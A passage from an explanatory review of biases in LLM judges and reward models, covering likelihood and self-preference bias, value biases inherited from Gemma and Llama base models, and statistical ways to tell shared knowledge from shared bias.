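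Ohi and colleagues then put eight strongly biased examples into the judging prompt, with the human ratings as the correct scores. For sentences written from data, GPT-3.5's overall bias fell from 0.38 to 0.32, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Llama's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and its correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.46, though this gain was not statistically significant. A judge can therefore become more accurate when its ratings follow likelihood less closely.

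Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, also found that judges of news summaries preferred text with lower perplexity, meaning more probable text. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), where judges compared answers in different languages, the correlation between their preferences and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, with the negative sign indicating a preference for lower perplexity. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, so likelihood did not explain all of its language bias.

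### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. A model usually assigns high probability to its own text, so a bias towards probable text could produce self-preference even if the model does not recognise the text as its own.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) investigated this using human votes from Chatbot Arena. They grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared how often model judges and people preferred the first response. Four of six older open models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. For most of the judges, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the responses was their own, which suggests that a judge's familiarity with a text affects its preference more than having written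 it.

Wataoka and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in GPT-4, whose perplexity they could not compute. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred its response, but in only 42.5% of the pairs where people preferred the other response. The researchers measured bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52.

But a large difference can occur without bias. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 95% of pairs, the judge is always right, and people choose the worse response 10% of the time. The judge then agrees with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, a difference of 0.67. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with gold judgements, which serve as estimates of the responses' true quality.

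Recent tests suggest that familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) divided the texts into four groups by perplexity for each of nine open judges. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference, and in the group with the lowest perplexity the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity therefore can't easily explain all the bias on programming, although perplexity still varies within each group.

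*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for text quality and each judge's severity. But telling judges that a text was their own or another model's changed the scores they gave to the same text. Differences in likelihood between texts can't explain that effect.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges' preference for models from their own family, without letting judges score their own answers. It records the probability the judge assigns to each answer, then measures how the estimated family preference changes when the analysis includes this likelihood. A smaller preference would fit a bias towards probable text, but would not prove that likelihood is the cause. Similar training data could separately make a family's answers more probable and its style more appealing to the judge.

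### Reward scores and relative likelihood

Fein and colleagues looked for a related bias in ordinary reward models. Their measure, relative likelihood, removes what makes a text predictable to language models in general. For each response y to a question x, they computed

s_m = log p_m(y | x) / number of bytes in y,

where m is one of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. If one model gives a response −0.50 per byte and the median of the other nine is −0.60, its relative likelihood is +0.10.

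The responses came from 24 language models answering real user requests. The correlations with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, but they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They were positive for some models and negative for others. The correlations remained statistically significant when Fein and colleagues averaged the other models' scores instead of taking the median, or divided by the number of tokens or characters.

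These correlations are small partly because the measure removes everything the language models predict equally well. The removed part could contain much of what response likelihood and a reward have in common.

Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as a sign that reward models reward or penalise the styles of particular language models. That is plausible, but the analysis does not control for answer quality. A more capable language model may assign higher probability to correct answers than other models do, and a good reward model would also score those answers higher.

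### Values inherited from a base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for a common cause in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, using 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. They used word lists compiled by psychologists to compare two groups of values. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

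When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

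Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models' own probabilities when they ranked 82 nouns by log-probability under Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training.

They also wanted to find the largest differences between two language models across the whole vocabulary. The implicit reward formula suggests subtracting one log-probability from the other, but this gives huge scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore used the mixture-weighted log-ratio,

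MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the two models. Weighting by the average probability removes differences that would have no visible effect on the models' answers, as these invented numbers show.

| Token | p | q | Log-ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Junk token | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

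The plain log-ratio ranks the junk token first, while the weighted one puts "Freedom" first. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score and reverses the ranking.

To test MWLR, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". They checked whether eight candidate measures could recover these words by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. Four measures, including MWLR, ranked all ten words in the top ten when the prompt used the same chat format as the training. Without that format, MWLR tied with a measure that weights the log-ratio by q alone. They write in the main text that MWLR outperformed all the others, but they preferred it to the tied measure because it gives the same ranking in reverse when the models are swapped.

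In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, and only a piece of text formatting scored lower. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes. These comparisons reuse the same few models and a single prompt, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 independent tests.

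The best evidence that the starting model causes the difference comes from an experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap in values narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap.

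A reward model and the language model it came from can agree because both inherited the same values. Someone who scored these words using only Llama models might mistake the agreement on "freedom" for evidence about human preferences, but Gemma models would support "love" just as consistently. The experiments used a separate scoring layer, so they provide only indirect evidence about prompted judgements, which use the same weights without an added layer.

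### Agreement that comes from training

Training a model to make its two scores agree makes their agreement less informative, because the scores are less independent. The training loss falls as agreement rises, whether the ranking they agree on is right or wrong. RankAlign training, for example, raised the correlation between the two scores on trivia questions but left one model rejecting every correct answer.

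The reply to this objection is that accuracy can still improve on labels kept out of training. Rodriguez and colleagues tested their method, FLORA, on new coding problems and measured how often Gemma 4's corrected likelihood ranked a correct solution above a wrong one. With FLORA, this rate rose from 72.9% to 94.2%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples. The capital letters that marked correct solutions may have helped, however. For Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning did better, reaching 94.1% against FLORA's 88.9%.

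Selecting training examples by agreement can also go wrong. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma 2 only on examples where its likelihood and verdict agreed, its ranking accuracy on instruction-following fell from 78.2% to 58.7%. Zhou and colleagues had better results with a stronger starting model. On RewardBench, accuracy on the pairs where both scores agreed rose over successive rounds with their consistency training and fell without it. In both cases, outside labels are needed to tell whether the model improved, because a higher correlation shows only that training made the two scores agree more.

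### What disagreement shows

The two routes can agree on every pair and still have any error rate, because they can make the same mistakes. But if one answer in a pair is better and the routes pick different answers, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. The two scores from Zhou and colleagues' self-rewarding model disagreed on about 50% of pairs, so their average error rate must have been at least about 25%, provided each pair had a better answer.

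Disagreement alone does not show which score is wrong. In the noble-gas example, the low likelihood of oganesson reflects how rarely people mention it, so the disagreement is no reason to doubt the Yes verdict. Random variation in written ratings can also cause disagreement.

To find out which route is more accurate, researchers need to label only the pairs on which the routes disagree, because both routes are right or both are wrong on the rest. Suppose the routes disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and the verdict is right on 120 of these and the likelihood on 80. The verdict is then 4 percentage points more accurate over all 1,000 pairs. To find errors that the routes share, researchers must also label some of the pairs on which the routes agree.

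### Separating shared knowledge from shared bias

With outside labels, researchers can count how often both routes make the same mistake. For example, if each route is right on 70% of pairs and the two agree on 80%, both are wrong on 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 9%. If the mistakes they share mostly favour longer or more familiar answers, a shared bias is a likely cause.

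Shared mistakes may come from hard questions rather than a shared bias. Suppose each route is right on 90% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each and independent errors within each group. Each route is then right on 70% of pairs overall, and the two agree on 66%, compared with the 58% expected if their errors were independent across all pairs. Researchers should therefore compare errors on questions of similar difficulty.

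Outside labels can also be biased. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that predictors using only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A model might match such labels by favouring the same surface features as the people who wrote them.

Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. Researchers could apply this test to both routes. Replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" would lower an answer's likelihood without making it less correct. If the prompted judgement also became less favourable, that would suggest a shared bias towards common wording. Changing one digit in a correct calculation should make the prompted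 judgement less favourable, even if the likelihood hardly changes.

Statistical controls are cheaper but harder to interpret. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores agree after removing their linear relationship with a third variable:

r₁₂·₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

Suppose likelihood and verdicts correlate at 0.50, and shortness correlates at 0.60 with likelihood and 0.50 with verdicts. Controlling for length reduces the correlation between likelihood and verdicts to 0.29. This drop does not prove a bias towards short answers, because shorter answers may be better if the long ones contain padding.

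Controlling for word frequency can instead raise the correlation, as it did in the noble-gas example. A change in either direction therefore needs checking against labels.

Researchers can also remove a bias from the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues identified a direction in each reward model's internal state that distinguished long answers from short ones, and removed it. On general user requests, this reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. A similar correction, made with mathematics answers, lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers do not expect such a simple correction to work for the bias towards particular models' styles, which seems more closely mixed with other signals.

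Finally, researchers can compare one model's likelihoods with another model's verdicts. If the two agree less across model families than within one model, part of the agreement within that model probably comes from its own knowledge or biases. If they agree equally well, as Song and colleagues found for closely related OLMo-2 models, the agreement comes from something the models share. That could still be a bias, since GPT-3.5's rating errors followed Llama's likelihoods.

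The conclusion also depends on which model families are compared. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. Comparing only Gemma and Qwen could therefore make a preference for "love" look well supported, when adding Llama would show that it depends on the base model.
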